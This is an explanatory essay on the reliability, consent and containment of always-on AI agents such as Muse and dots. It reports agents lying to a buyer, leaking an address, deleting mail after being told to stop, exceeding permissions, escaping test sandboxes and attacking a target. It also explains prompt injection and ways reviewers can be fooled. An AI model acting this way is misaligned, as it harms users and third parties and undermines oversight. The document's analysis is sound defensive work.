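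In a follow-up experiment, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Users may therefore learn little about how any agent will act by asking it beforehand.

### Five kinds of failure

These incidents have different causes, so a fix for one may not prevent another. The table sorts failures into five kinds. The examples from Robb and Aten hold only if their accounts are correct, and the last example is invented.

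| Kind of failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | The agent pursues something the user doesn't want | Muse treats any sale as a success and accepts a low offer |
| Exceeded authority | The agent does something the user has not allowed | OpenClaw deletes mail that it was supposed to leave alone |
| False statement to an outsider | The agent gives a third party wrong information | Muse tells the buyer that Robb is there |
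| False report to the user | The agent gives the user a wrong account of what it did | Muse misdescribes its reading of Aten's messages |
| Plain error | The agent has the right goal and permission but gets a step wrong | An agent books a flat viewing for the wrong Thursday |

One incident can involve several kinds of failure. In the keyboard sale, Muse may have misread the goal when it took the low price and exceeded its authority when it gave out the address. It then made a false statement to the buyer. The institute's test involved both an attack and the use of fake accounts to deceive an outsider.

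The outcome alone often doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. Suppose an agent sells a keyboard for $40 and the owner is annoyed. If the owner had set a minimum of $60, the agent exceeded its authority. If he had set none but wanted a decent price more than a quick sale, it misread his goal. If the buyer offered $40 and the agent read it as $70, it made a plain error. The buyer sees the same message in all three cases, as does a journalist who later reads the screenshots.

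The distinction matters because better models don't reduce all five kinds equally. A model that reads pages more accurately should make fewer plain errors, but it won't necessarily stay within its permissions. In Pei and colleagues' "kitchen sneakers" scenario, the stronger model overstepped a permission that the weaker one respected. A more capable agent can think of more ways to help, including some the user never allowed.

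False reports to the user are especially troublesome because they hide the other failures. A user who finds a wrong booking can cancel it, but if the agent has reported that everything went well, she has no reason to look. Muse does not seem to have misled Robb in this way. Its message described the angry buyer, the bad rating and its own false reply. But it came too late for him to do anything about the pickup, and late reporting doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table.

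### How often do agents get things wrong?

Incidents can show how agents fail, but measuring how often they fail requires tests that record successes too. Tests on real websites are the closest to what a proactive agent does. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue, Qi and colleagues gave web agents 300 tasks on 136 live sites and had people judge the results. The best agent, OpenAI's Operator, completed about 61% of the tasks, and several others only around 30%. Some of these agents had scored far higher on an older benchmark with easier tasks.

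Current agents are much better than those, but the gap between the two benchmarks is still a reason to be wary of any single success rate, since a provider can make its agent look good by choosing easy tasks. Live sites also change from week to week, so even an accurate result may not hold for long.

An agent that succeeds on average may still be unpredictable from one run to the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured reliability separately from average success by checking whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, copes with small changes, can tell when it is likely to fail, and avoids severe mistakes. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly, even though the models had become much more capable.

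Kelly and colleagues at Google found a similar gap in newer models. Their *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the five averaged 86%.

The drop shows that the model doesn't always fail on the same questions. If it always failed on the same 3%, its score would stay at 97% however many times each question was repeated. If each try instead had its own 3% chance of failure, the model would answer only 0.97⁵, or about 86%, of the questions correctly five times in a row. The real test also varied the questions, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

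This matters for an always-on agent because it repeats the same tasks. If a user sees it read a listing page correctly once, that doesn't show it will do so every time. The study also traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did on text. Many agents work from screenshots of web pages, so an agent could plan a purchase sensibly and still misread which box is ticked.

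None of these figures is an error rate for Muse, dots or Duet. Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so ordinary tasks may well be easier. But ordinary tasks can also lack the known right answer that an exam question has. The seller of a keyboard, for example, may not have decided what price he would accept. Pei and colleagues' annotators judged open choices of this kind, and even the best model did much worse on them.

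### How small error rates add up

Even a low error rate can produce regular mistakes if an agent acts often enough. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a day and gets 99.5% of them right, which is a fairly generous assumption. In a 30-day month it takes 600 actions, so the user can expect 600 × 0.005 = 3 errors.

The chance that all 600 actions go well is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one error is about 95%. The chance of at least one error is about even over a week and less than 10% on any given day, so the agent will seem reliable most of the time.

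| Actions that go right | Expected errors a month | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 99.5% | 3 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 6% |

A user who wants no errors in 19 months out of 20 would need an agent that makes only about one error in 11,700 actions, a rate almost 60 times lower than that of an agent with 99.5% accuracy. At 98% accuracy, the top of the range for single tries in Kelly and colleagues' exam, she would have 12 errors a month.

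The same arithmetic applies within a task. If a task needs ten actions and each goes right 99.5% of the time, about one task in 20 will contain at least one error. Selling a keyboard can easily take ten actions, since the agent has to read messages, answer questions, agree on a price and arrange the pickup.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but often they are not. An agent that wrongly treats its user as being at home may send three false messages because of that one mistake. If errors always came in threes, the user would still average three a month, but the chance of having any in a given month would fall to about 63%, and the months with errors would have more of them on average.

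The errors also vary widely in severity. Most of the 20 daily actions might be drafts and reminders, where a mistake takes a few seconds to correct. If only one error in a hundred is serious, this user can expect one of those about every three years. Whether that is acceptable depends on what counts as serious. Overpaying for a keyboard is a small loss, but sending a home address to the wrong person may do more harm.

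A provider sees these errors across all its users. Zuckerberg's figures for October imply that about 2.5 million people used Muse on a given day. If each of their agents took 20 actions and got 99.5% right, there would be 250,000 errors a day. If one action in a million went as badly as the keyboard sale, there would be 50 such cases a day.

### What anecdotes cannot show

An agent that makes one bad action in a million could still produce 50 such cases a day, so a handful of news stories can't show whether an agent is reliable. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of actions, and the stories about Muse don't include a count of the sales, bookings and messages that went well. Sataua notes that many people rave about what these agents do for them, but their praise doesn't provide that count either.

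The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Robb reviews technology for a living and Aten writes columns, so both had an audience. A stranger outside one's home makes a better story than a reminder sent to the wrong colleague, so dramatic failures look more common relative to dull ones than they are.

Other failures go unnoticed. Robb knew about the 9:27 reply because Muse told him. If the buyer had left without complaining and Muse had reported only that the sale had fallen through, Robb might never have found out. A seller whose agent accepts $40 from someone who would have paid $60 may be happy with the sale. There can therefore be far fewer complaints than errors, even if each complaint gets plenty of attention.

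Singleton's defence of Muse has the same weakness as the complaints, because he did not say how many similar reports Meta had investigated or how many users had noticed a problem and not reported it. Even if Muse had permission in every earlier case, that would not show it had permission in Robb's. Those earlier cases could also mean that people often give permissions they don't understand, which would be a different problem with the product.

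A user's own good experience is limited evidence too. Suppose she checks everything her agent does for a month and finds no mistake in 600 actions. She can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 0.5%, or an average of three errors a month. If the agent gains access to her bank account or starts writing to strangers, she can't infer much about the new work from that month, just as Yue couldn't infer much about her real inbox from her test one.

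If Meta's logs confirmed that Muse gave out Robb's address without permission, that one case would show that Muse doesn't always ask before sensitive actions. To find out how often it fails to ask, Meta would have to count the addresses Muse has disclosed and check a random sample against what the users had allowed. The sample would need to include sales that nobody complained about.

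## How can a user consent to actions that nobody has listed in advance?

To count how often Muse oversteps its permissions, Meta would first have to establish what its users have permitted. That is hard when someone has simply told an agent to "handle" something, and a short argument suggests that the trouble goes deeper than vague wording:

1. A person consents to an action only if she knows what she is agreeing to.
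2. A proactive agent is useful because it takes actions that its user has not specified.
3. When she gives it standing permission, she therefore doesn't know which actions she is agreeing to.
4. So her standing permission may not amount to consent to each action the agent takes under it.

If this is right, an agent could act without consent even if its user ticked every box during set-up. But people have long delegated work to human assistants with equally loose instructions, and few would say that an assistant who books a train ticket does so without his employer's consent.

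### Delegating to a human assistant

Suppose a manager asks her assistant to arrange her travel to a conference in Leeds. She doesn't know which train he will choose, but if he books the 8:15, she has plainly agreed to it. She hasn't agreed to a private plane, though that would also get her to Leeds. The first premise is therefore too strong, because she can consent to an action without knowing in advance exactly what it will be. She only needs to know roughly what kinds of action to expect, what they are for and how badly they could turn out.

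Even this weaker premise is a problem for agents. The manager needn't rule out the plane because she and her assistant both know how people in their office travel. If the only seat left costs three times the usual fare, the assistant will probably ask first, since he would have to justify the expense. She has also seen how he handled her last ten trips. A language model has learned many such customs from its training text, but a new user has little basis for predicting how it will interpret her words. Even a strong model can interpret a permission too broadly, as with the "kitchen sneakers" message.

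The second premise doesn't distinguish noticing from acting. In one example from OpenAI, an agent called a dot notices an unexpected increase in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal. She never asked it to watch the bill, and most of the benefit comes from its noticing the increase. She loses little if it then waits for her approval before switching her to another company. A good human assistant often works this way too, bringing a letter that is ready to sign. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes the agents as "built to handle everything", but an agent can look into everything without being free to act on all of it. The premise is most convincing for opportunities that can't wait, such as a flat that will be gone by noon.

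Standing permission covers only the actions that the user could reasonably have expected when she gave it, whether or not she likes the result. A user who lets the agent book any flat viewing this week has consented to a viewing at an hour when it pours with rain. She has not consented to the agent offering the landlord six months' rent in advance to beat the other applicants, even if she is delighted with the flat.

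The user must also be able to withdraw consent. OpenAI lets users pause a dot at any time, and Meta lets them change Muse's access to a service or disconnect it. Neither control can undo an email that the agent has already sent.

### Five ways to give permission

In the most cautious design, the agent asks for the user's approval every time. Work, an agent from the French company Mistral, stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. OpenAI takes this approach to spending. Ortiz reports that Wallet, a feature for buying things within ChatGPT, completes purchases with the user's approval.

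An approval counts as consent only if the user understands what she is approving. Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a preview that reads "Cancel flight AA123 to San Francisco" rather than one that shows the software command and a booking code. The approval also has to be for a specific action. Lecture slides from UT Austin tie an approval to one exact action, including its content, targets and time. If any of these changes, or the approval expires, the agent has to ask again. For example, approval for a viewing at three on Thursday doesn't cover one at five.

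If a user gives standing permission for a class of actions, the agent can skip most of these questions. Muse lets a user choose whether the agent may only read her email or also send it. But permission to send email covers a resignation letter as well as a request to view a flat. A class defined by its purpose, such as "requests to view flats in Mill Street", is closer to what she means to allow.

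The user can further narrow the class of actions she allows by setting limits on amount, recipient or time. Muse's permissions can apply to a single task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Such limits are dependable because ordinary software can check an amount or a date without interpreting anything, but they can leave gaps. A limit of $50 per payment allows twenty payments of $49 unless there is also a limit on the total, and a list of approved recipients doesn't restrict what the agent tells them.

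Rules in plain language can fill some of these gaps. A user can easily write "Don't tell any agency why I'm moving", which would be hard to express as a number. Users set their preferences for how a dot takes action through OpenAI's Custom Rules. They need some foresight to think of the right rules, and there is already advice, such as Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*.

Any rule in words also needs interpreting. If the user writes "Ask before you contact anyone I don't know", the agent has to decide whether she knows a letting agent she met once. Anthropic faced this problem when it built an automatic check for Claude Code, its programming agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up" some work does not authorise mass deletion, and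 "can we fix this?" is only a question. The check still let some dangerous actions through. In these cases it had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, sometimes by treating approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one.

A rule must also stay in force as long as the agent runs, which Yue's instruction to OpenClaw did not. Software that stores rules separately and applies them before each action would avoid that failure.

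OpenAI makes proactive research read-only, so a dot can look freely but can't act on what it finds. If it reads a letter from the user's landlord about her lease, it can't write to a letting agency, however sure it is that she needs a flat. It can prepare the request and show it to her, and if she likes the idea, she can assign the job to the dot. Her Custom Rules and OpenAI's separate check then govern what the dot does.

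Muse's permissions depend more on the service it is using than on whether the user or Muse started the task. Meta's announcement doesn't describe a read-only mode for tasks Muse starts itself, although Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions. A user could give Muse read-only access, but then it couldn't send the emails she had asked for either. OpenAI's design doesn't make users choose between blocking actions they didn't request and allowing ones they did.

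If an agent can search freely but needs approval before it acts, the user consents to the search in general and to each action as it comes up. This answers much of the consent argument, but it assumes that searching does no harm and that the user reads what she approves.

### Information given for one purpose

Aten objected to Muse reading his messages, although its suggestion was useful. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* helps explain such objections. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that people who share information in a particular setting expect it to travel only in ways that suit that setting. A description of an information flow has to state who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes, for example in confidence. A change in any of these can make the flow improper,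 even if the information stays the same.

Suppose the user has emailed her doctor about a bad knee. The agent reads the email and, trying to help, tells a letting agency that she needs a ground-floor flat because of her knee. Although she let the agent read her mail, she told the doctor about her knee in confidence, so that he could treat her. The letting agency has different interests, and might wonder whether she can keep working and paying rent. The agent could have asked for a ground-floor flat without giving the reason.

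The information may also concern someone other than the user. When Muse recalls friends' dietary restrictions before a dinner party, it uses what they told their host so that she could feed them. Planning the menu around a friend's allergy fits that purpose, but mentioning it to the other guests may not. The host's permission isn't enough for Muse to do so, because the information is about her friend.

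Existing expectations are less helpful when a practice is new. Few people have a settled view on whether software may read a friend's message overnight to plan a menu. Nissenbaum allows that a new flow of information can be legitimate if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did, so some agents that read mail may be acceptable under her theory. But people can disagree about whether an agent meets that test, and a provider will tend to judge its own product generously.

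The theory also shows a limit of read-only access. A dot that can't send anything during its research might still put what it read into a later draft, and a user who skims the draft may miss the sentence about her knee. A rule such as "Use medical mail only for medical appointments" would restrict how the dot uses the information. Muse's users can tell it to forget specific things, but they first have to realise that it has learned them.

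### Do people read what they approve?

According to Riley, OpenAI tells users to review a dot's consequential work because the agents "can still make mistakes". The best evidence on how carefully people do this comes from programmers using Claude Code, which traditionally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's account of how it built the automatic check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

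If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

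The testers missed more than six dangerous commands for every one they caught, so objections to the test would have to explain a large share of those misses to make such reviewing look reliable. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. A dangerous computer command may also be harder to recognise than a question about giving a stranger one's address. And Anthropic had an interest in showing that people review badly, because it published the result to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check.

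If the user in the example based on Horvitz's formula approves unwanted actions as often as the testers approved dangerous commands, asking her loses most of its value. The agent should ask only when the probability that she wants the flat is between roughly 0.90 and 0.92, and should stay silent when it is lower.

Frequent questions also lead people to grant permissions that are far too broad. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for commands, and many of these rules let the agent run almost any command. About 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These users formally consented to a huge range of actions, but probably because they wanted the questions to stop.

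Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, according to figures reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder is less impressed by the increase in interruptions, and even experienced users let more than nine turns in ten pass without interrupting.

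Supervising this way suits a programmer who has the agent open on her screen. It works less well for an agent that acts while its user is asleep, and watching can't stop a message the agent has already sent. People who stay with a product for hundreds of sessions may also have been more confident from the start.

### Fewer and better questions

If people stop reading questions because there are too many, a provider can ask only about decisions that matter. Axios reports that Meta's executives gave this reason for Muse's design, since people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Muse therefore lets previously authorised, lower-risk tasks proceed and asks about more sensitive ones.

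Claude Code provides some evidence for this approach. Its users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan shows the user what the agent is trying to achieve before work begins, so she can spot a misunderstanding. The two figures aren't directly comparable, however, because a user may reject a plan to get a better design without having noticed any danger, and plans may contain more to disagree with.

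The testers' results suggest that asking fewer questions would help but not solve the problem. Testers blocked 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% late in one, though this decline may partly reflect differences between the people who had long sessions and those who had short ones. Since testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early on, the wording and choice of questions probably matter as well.

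Smashing Magazine recommends making the user pause before an irreversible or high-stakes action and showing a preview of the main steps with a clear set of choices. Some people already draw such a line themselves. Kai, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, uses the automatic check for all the code he writes, but when Claude reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he reads each review himself because it affects another team. An agent that writes to landlords could sensibly follow the same rule and ask the user first when a mistake would affect someone else.

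In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. This review may well stop more dangerous actions than a tired user would. But its approval of an action is only a prediction that the user would allow it. She has consented to the action only if her request or standing permission covers it.

### Levels of autonomy

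*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by how involved the user is in their work, and names each level after the user's role. The descriptions below draw on that paper and on the summary in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the levels to rate risk in companies. The flat-hunting examples are invented.

| Level and user's role | How the work is divided | In the flat hunt |
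|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user directs every action | She tells the agent which site to search |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and act, and she can take over at any point | They build a shortlist together, and she edits its messages |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads but asks for her knowledge and preferences | It runs the search and asks whether a ground-floor flat would do |
| 4. Approver | The agent involves her only if it fails, meets a high risk or needs approval | It arranges the viewings and asks before it pays a deposit |
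| 5. Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only monitor it or switch it off | It signs a lease, and she finds out from the activity log |

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, explains that Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability, meaning how well an agent does on benchmarks. The survey contrasts this with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, who expect autonomy to rise as AI becomes more capable. Separating the two is more useful for questions of consent, because a provider can run an excellent model at level 2, and receiving a better model in an update doesn't mean a user has agreed to let it do more.

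The levels don't depend on who started the task, so a search the user requested and one the agent started itself can both be at level 4. A product can also operate at more than one level. A dot's unassigned research is close to level 5, since the user can watch or pause it but has no part in it, while its purchases are at level 4. It therefore makes more sense to set a level for each kind of action than for the whole agent.

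Most of the difficulty is at level 4, where users may set the conditions for approval before the agent begins. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless approvals" at this level, and the coding study suggests that their concern is justified. One answer is to settle more questions beforehand, while the user is still paying attention, and leave only a few for later.

### A permission to sell one bicycle

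Suppose someone wants an agent to sell her old bicycle. "Sell my bicycle" would leave the agent to guess the lowest price she would take and what it may tell buyers. She could write this instead:

| Term | What she tells the agent |
|---|---|
| Item | Sell my blue city bicycle, advertised on one marketplace at $180. |
| Price | Accept one offer of $140 or more, in cash, if we can agree on a time. You may bargain, but don't reveal the minimum. |
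| Disclosures | Give the frame size, age and condition, including the worn rear tyre. Don't give my surname, address or phone number, or my reason for selling. |
| Meeting | Offer Saturday from 10 to 12 or Sunday from 2 to 4, outside the central library. Ask me before you confirm a time. |
| My whereabouts | Don't tell a buyer that I'm on my way or have arrived unless I've told you so. |
| Expiry | Stop when the bicycle is sold, when I cancel or after 14 days, whichever comes first. |
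| Anything else | Ask me. |

A buyer named Dana offers $130. The agent can reply with $155 without asking the seller, since she has allowed it to bargain. Dana agrees to $150 and suggests Saturday at 11. The agent now asks the seller its first question: "Meet Dana outside the central library on Saturday at 11 and sell the bicycle for $150 in cash?" She can answer in a few seconds because the question contains everything she needs. If Dana then asks to come at 11:45, the agent has to ask again because the seller agreed to be there at 11, even though the new time is still within the permitted hours.

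Another buyer offers $170 if the seller delivers the bicycle. The price is above the minimum, but she hasn't said anything about delivery, so the agent asks her. When a third buyer wants her address to work out how far away she lives, the agent gives the library's location instead. That rule would also have kept Robb's address from his buyer in Toronto.

Without the word "one" in the price term, the agent could accept every offer above $140 and promise the same bicycle to three people. The rule about her whereabouts deals with false assurances, which a price limit can't prevent.

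Software can enforce the minimum price, the permitted hours and the expiry date exactly, and it can block messages that contain the seller's address. The ban on revealing her reason for selling is harder to enforce, because a message such as "she won't need it in her new city" reveals the reason without stating it. She could reduce that risk by not telling the agent why she is selling, though it may already have read the reason in her mail.

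If the agent sells the bicycle for $140 on Monday and someone offers $175 on Tuesday, she may be unhappy that she missed out on $35. She still consented to the sale, because she chose the minimum price and told the agent to accept the first offer that met it.

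## What can block, stop or undo a wrong action?

The bicycle seller told her agent not to give out her address. If that rule exists only in the agent's instructions, a buyer may be able to override it with a message aimed at the agent, claiming that the sale can't go ahead without an address. Providers therefore put barriers around the agent that should hold even when it has been fooled. Some wrong actions will still get through, and how much harm they do depends on how quickly someone can stop the agent and how much of its work can be reversed.

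### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text, planted in a page or message, that an agent reads as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the user's request, its stored memories and the page it has just loaded as one stream of text, and has to judge which parts to obey. Providers label the parts and train models to distrust text from strangers, but labels help only if the model follows them. *Where the check lives* (2026) gives an example from Claude Code's Projects feature, in which several Claude sessions work together. Labels show a session whether a message comes from the user or another session. Other software in the product can block dangerous commands, but nothing enforces the labels.

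The programmer Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), explains that planted text can lead to data theft when an agent has access to private information, reads text that strangers can write, and can send something out. An agent that sells a bicycle online meets all three conditions. Removing any one of them blocks the theft, and OpenAI's read-only rule for a dot's unassigned research removes most of its ability to send things out. But an agent that sells things needs to answer buyers. An always-on agent adds to the risk because nobody may be watching when it reads the planted text, and it may store the text in its memory and act on it days later.

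Defences have made these attacks less successful. Anthropic reported in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) that 23.6% of attacks on its browser agent worked without its new defences and 11.2% with them. Models have improved a lot since then, but a newer comparison suggests the design around the model still matters. According to *Where the check lives*, researchers at Peking University tested a conventional denylist, which blocks forbidden actions by name, and 46 of 75 injected attacks got through. Only 3 got through their own system, CapScope, in which software outside the model's reach issues a pass for each permitted kind of action. CapScope took 316 seconds on average, against 145 for the denylist.

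CapScope was tested on so few attacks that its true failure rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 11%. Even the measured 4% would be uncomfortably high for an agent that reads strangers' messages all day. At that rate, if attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success in 17 attempts. Attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts may work better.

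Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that Muse Spark, the language model behind the Meta AI assistant, is susceptible to prompt injection when it works as an agent, like many similar models. The model therefore shouldn't be the only defence.

### How Meta contains Muse

Sheasha explains that Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. Suppose Muse is looking for a flat and reads a page containing a planted instruction to send the user's bank statements to a stranger. Several parts of the design should help stop Muse from sending them.

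Each Muse user has a separate virtual machine, a computer that exists as software in a data centre. It stores the user's files and the credentials for any service she connects. An attacker who took over one machine would not automatically reach another user's data. Muse does send the data the language model needs outside the machine, along with technical information about how the system is running.

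The agent runs in an isolated cell inside the machine, with its own files and a restricted network connection. Even if it gains full administrator rights in the cell, it has no special rights outside it. This isolation is particularly important for Muse because it builds its own tools and can edit itself. Meta keeps the security services outside the cell, where the agent can't edit them.

But isolation can fail. Wright (2026), in *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid*, recalls that OpenAI's agents had broken out of isolated test environments in the preceding months and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were research systems, not consumer products, but OpenAI had built the environments to contain them.

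Muse never receives the user's real passwords or card details. It works with surrogate tokens that stand in for them, while the real ones stay in an encrypted vault (Mathrubhumi, 2026). If planted text gets the agent to reveal all the data it holds, the attacker still doesn't get the password. But the agent can still misuse an account without the password. For example, if it has permission to send email, it can send the user's bank statements to the attacker.

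Two further checks apply to what the agent reads and does. A separate set of models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) inspects the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to detect prompt injection. All contact with the outside world then passes through what Meta calls the Sentinel, which the agent can't override. Computer scientists have long recommended this arrangement, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation in 1975. It means that a system checks whether every access to every object is authorized.

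In the example, the classifiers might recognise the planted text. If they missed it, the Sentinel might stop the email, but only if it could detect that the email was wrong. The Toronto keyboard sale shows how difficult that can be. If the design worked as Sheasha describes, the message with Robb's address and the reply "Yep I'm here!" both passed through the Sentinel. Sellers often send buyers their address, and nothing in the reply's wording shows that it is false. To block the reply, the Sentinel would have needed information about where Robb was.

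Mathrubhumi reports that pre-launch tests found Muse vulnerable to prompt injection, which occasionally bypassed its guardrails. Meta may have fixed those faults, since Sheasha writes that it hardened Muse against problems that its staff and outside researchers found. He also says that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Isolating the agent does not help if another part of the product leaks, as the exposed chat logs Wilkins reported in October suggest.

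Meta also pays people to find faults. Its bounty programme, which opened to everyone on launch day, awards up to $300,000 for a valid report and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. Such sums attract skilled researchers and show that Meta considers a successful attack possible, though not how likely one is.

### Automatic review

Wright reports that OpenAI trained dots not to do certain sensitive things, such as changing passwords or moving money between accounts. Training is a weaker safeguard than a barrier because it only makes the model less likely to attempt a transfer, while a barrier blocks the transfer whatever the model does. This is one reason for the separate check that OpenAI runs before a dot acts.

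OpenAI has published detailed results for a check of this kind, auto-review, which it built for its programming agent, Codex. It also lists auto-review among its controls for the persistent agents it runs internally, such as OpenClaw. The results come from programming, so they don't show how well a check on a dot would judge an email to a landlord.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for one agent to review another's actions before they happen. Codex works in a sandbox, a closed area where it can read files, edit some of them and run commands. It must ask before doing anything outside the sandbox. A second agent then considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action, and approves or refuses it. The two jobs are separate because an agent that is trying to finish a task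 has a reason to treat a refusal as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead.

In a typical sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to auto-review, which approved 713 and refused 7. Auto-review gives reasons when it refuses an action. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of the 7 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. Without auto-review, Codex would have asked the user 720 times.

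Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on artificial cases. It refused 99.3% of actions that resulted from the most serious kinds of prompt injection, such as theft of passwords. The figure fell to 90.2% when they included other kinds, such as destructive deletion, though many of the missed cases were arguably too minor to block. When the agent was overeager rather than under attack, the reviewer caught 90.3% of harmful actions. The testers in Anthropic's coding study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two tests used different cases, but the large gap suggests that an automatic reviewer is more dependable than a tired person.

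A reviewer that catches 90.3% of harmful actions misses 9.7% of them. If one request in 1,000 were harmful (an invented figure), the reviewer would let through about one harmful action in every 10,300 requests. A single user might not see one for years, but a provider that handles a million requests a day would let through about 97 daily.

The reviewer also can't stop actions it doesn't check. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer checks a request to visit a new website but not routine actions the agent already has permission to take. Under a similar rule, an agent allowed to use a marketplace could send its user's address to a buyer there without review. For an agent that deals with people, the rule for what needs review should therefore depend on a message's content and recipient, as well as on the website.

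A series of actions can also be harmful even if each one looks acceptable. *Where the check lives* cites an incident report by the research group Epoch AI about 40 agents that had an impossible task and instructions never to stop. In three hours, they made 36,411 calls to a decoy service Epoch had planted. That is only about five calls a minute per agent, so a reviewer that checked each call separately might have found little wrong. A monitor that counts actions over time and can pause the agent is better at catching this. Auto-review has a simple version, which ends a run after repeated refusals.

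### Does the checker make the same mistakes?

A common objection to automatic review is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. Codex's reviewer, for example, is itself a Codex agent. If one language model interprets "handle my listings" as including giving out an address, a similar model may well do the same.

A reviewer can miss many more errors when it shares the agent's misunderstandings. The agent with 99.5% accuracy makes three errors a month. If a reviewer checks everything it does and catches 90.3% of the errors, about 0.3 a month remain. But if half of the errors come from shared misunderstandings, and the reviewer catches only 10% of those and 90.3% of the rest, about 1.5 a month remain. A second reviewer of the same kind would hardly help with the shared errors. Tests on artificial cases won't reveal this problem if their writers chose dangers that models already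 recognise.

Giving the reviewer different information helps in some cases. If the reviewer sees the user's request and the proposed action but not the web page, text planted on the page can't fool it directly, but it also can't tell whether the agent read the price correctly. A provider could also use another company's model as the reviewer, although models trained on similar text may share some mistakes. A weaker model would be a poor choice, since Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and the user's intentions.

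Ordinary software has different weaknesses from a language model. A program that blocks any message containing the seller's street name will do so however persuasive the buyer is, but it will also block a harmless message about a shop in the same street and miss a description such as "the yellow house behind the library". The objection is therefore strongest for checks that depend on interpreting what the user meant, and weak for limits that a program can enforce exactly. A provider should use such limits wherever it can and leave only the remaining cases to a model.

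Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that auto-review can fail. People and programs they set to attack it found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where auto-review doesn't check. They recommend further monitoring, including of the model's written reasoning.

### Stopping an agent

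Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, points out that Yue's agent kept deleting her email even after she told it to stop. When he built an assistant for his own phone, he put the controls in the surrounding software, because otherwise "the control and the actor live in the same location". The model has to interpret a typed "stop" like any other text, but a real pause button stops the software from calling the model and from carrying out its actions.

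The pause button must also stop everything the agent has started, including sub-agents, scheduled jobs and queued messages, which would keep running if only the conversation were paused. Stopping partway through a task can also cause problems. If the agent has cancelled the old flat viewing but not yet booked the new one, the user has neither, so the pause screen should show what is unfinished.

Limits on an agent keep working while the user is asleep and can't press a stop button. If an agent may spend $50 a day and the user checks her account once a week, it can't lose more than $350 before she notices, whether the cause is a misread page, a vague instruction or an attack. A similar limit could apply to messages, so that an agent looking for a flat could write to only three new people a day and couldn't contact every letting agency in town overnight.

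The software can also delay a message. If it had held Muse's 9:27 reply for 15 minutes, the buyer, who left at 9:38, would not have received the false assurance while he waited. A delay helps only if somebody checks the message in that time, and it also slows the agent's replies to honest buyers. Delays suit messages such as an email drafted at three in the morning, which can usually wait until the user is up.

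### What the user can take back

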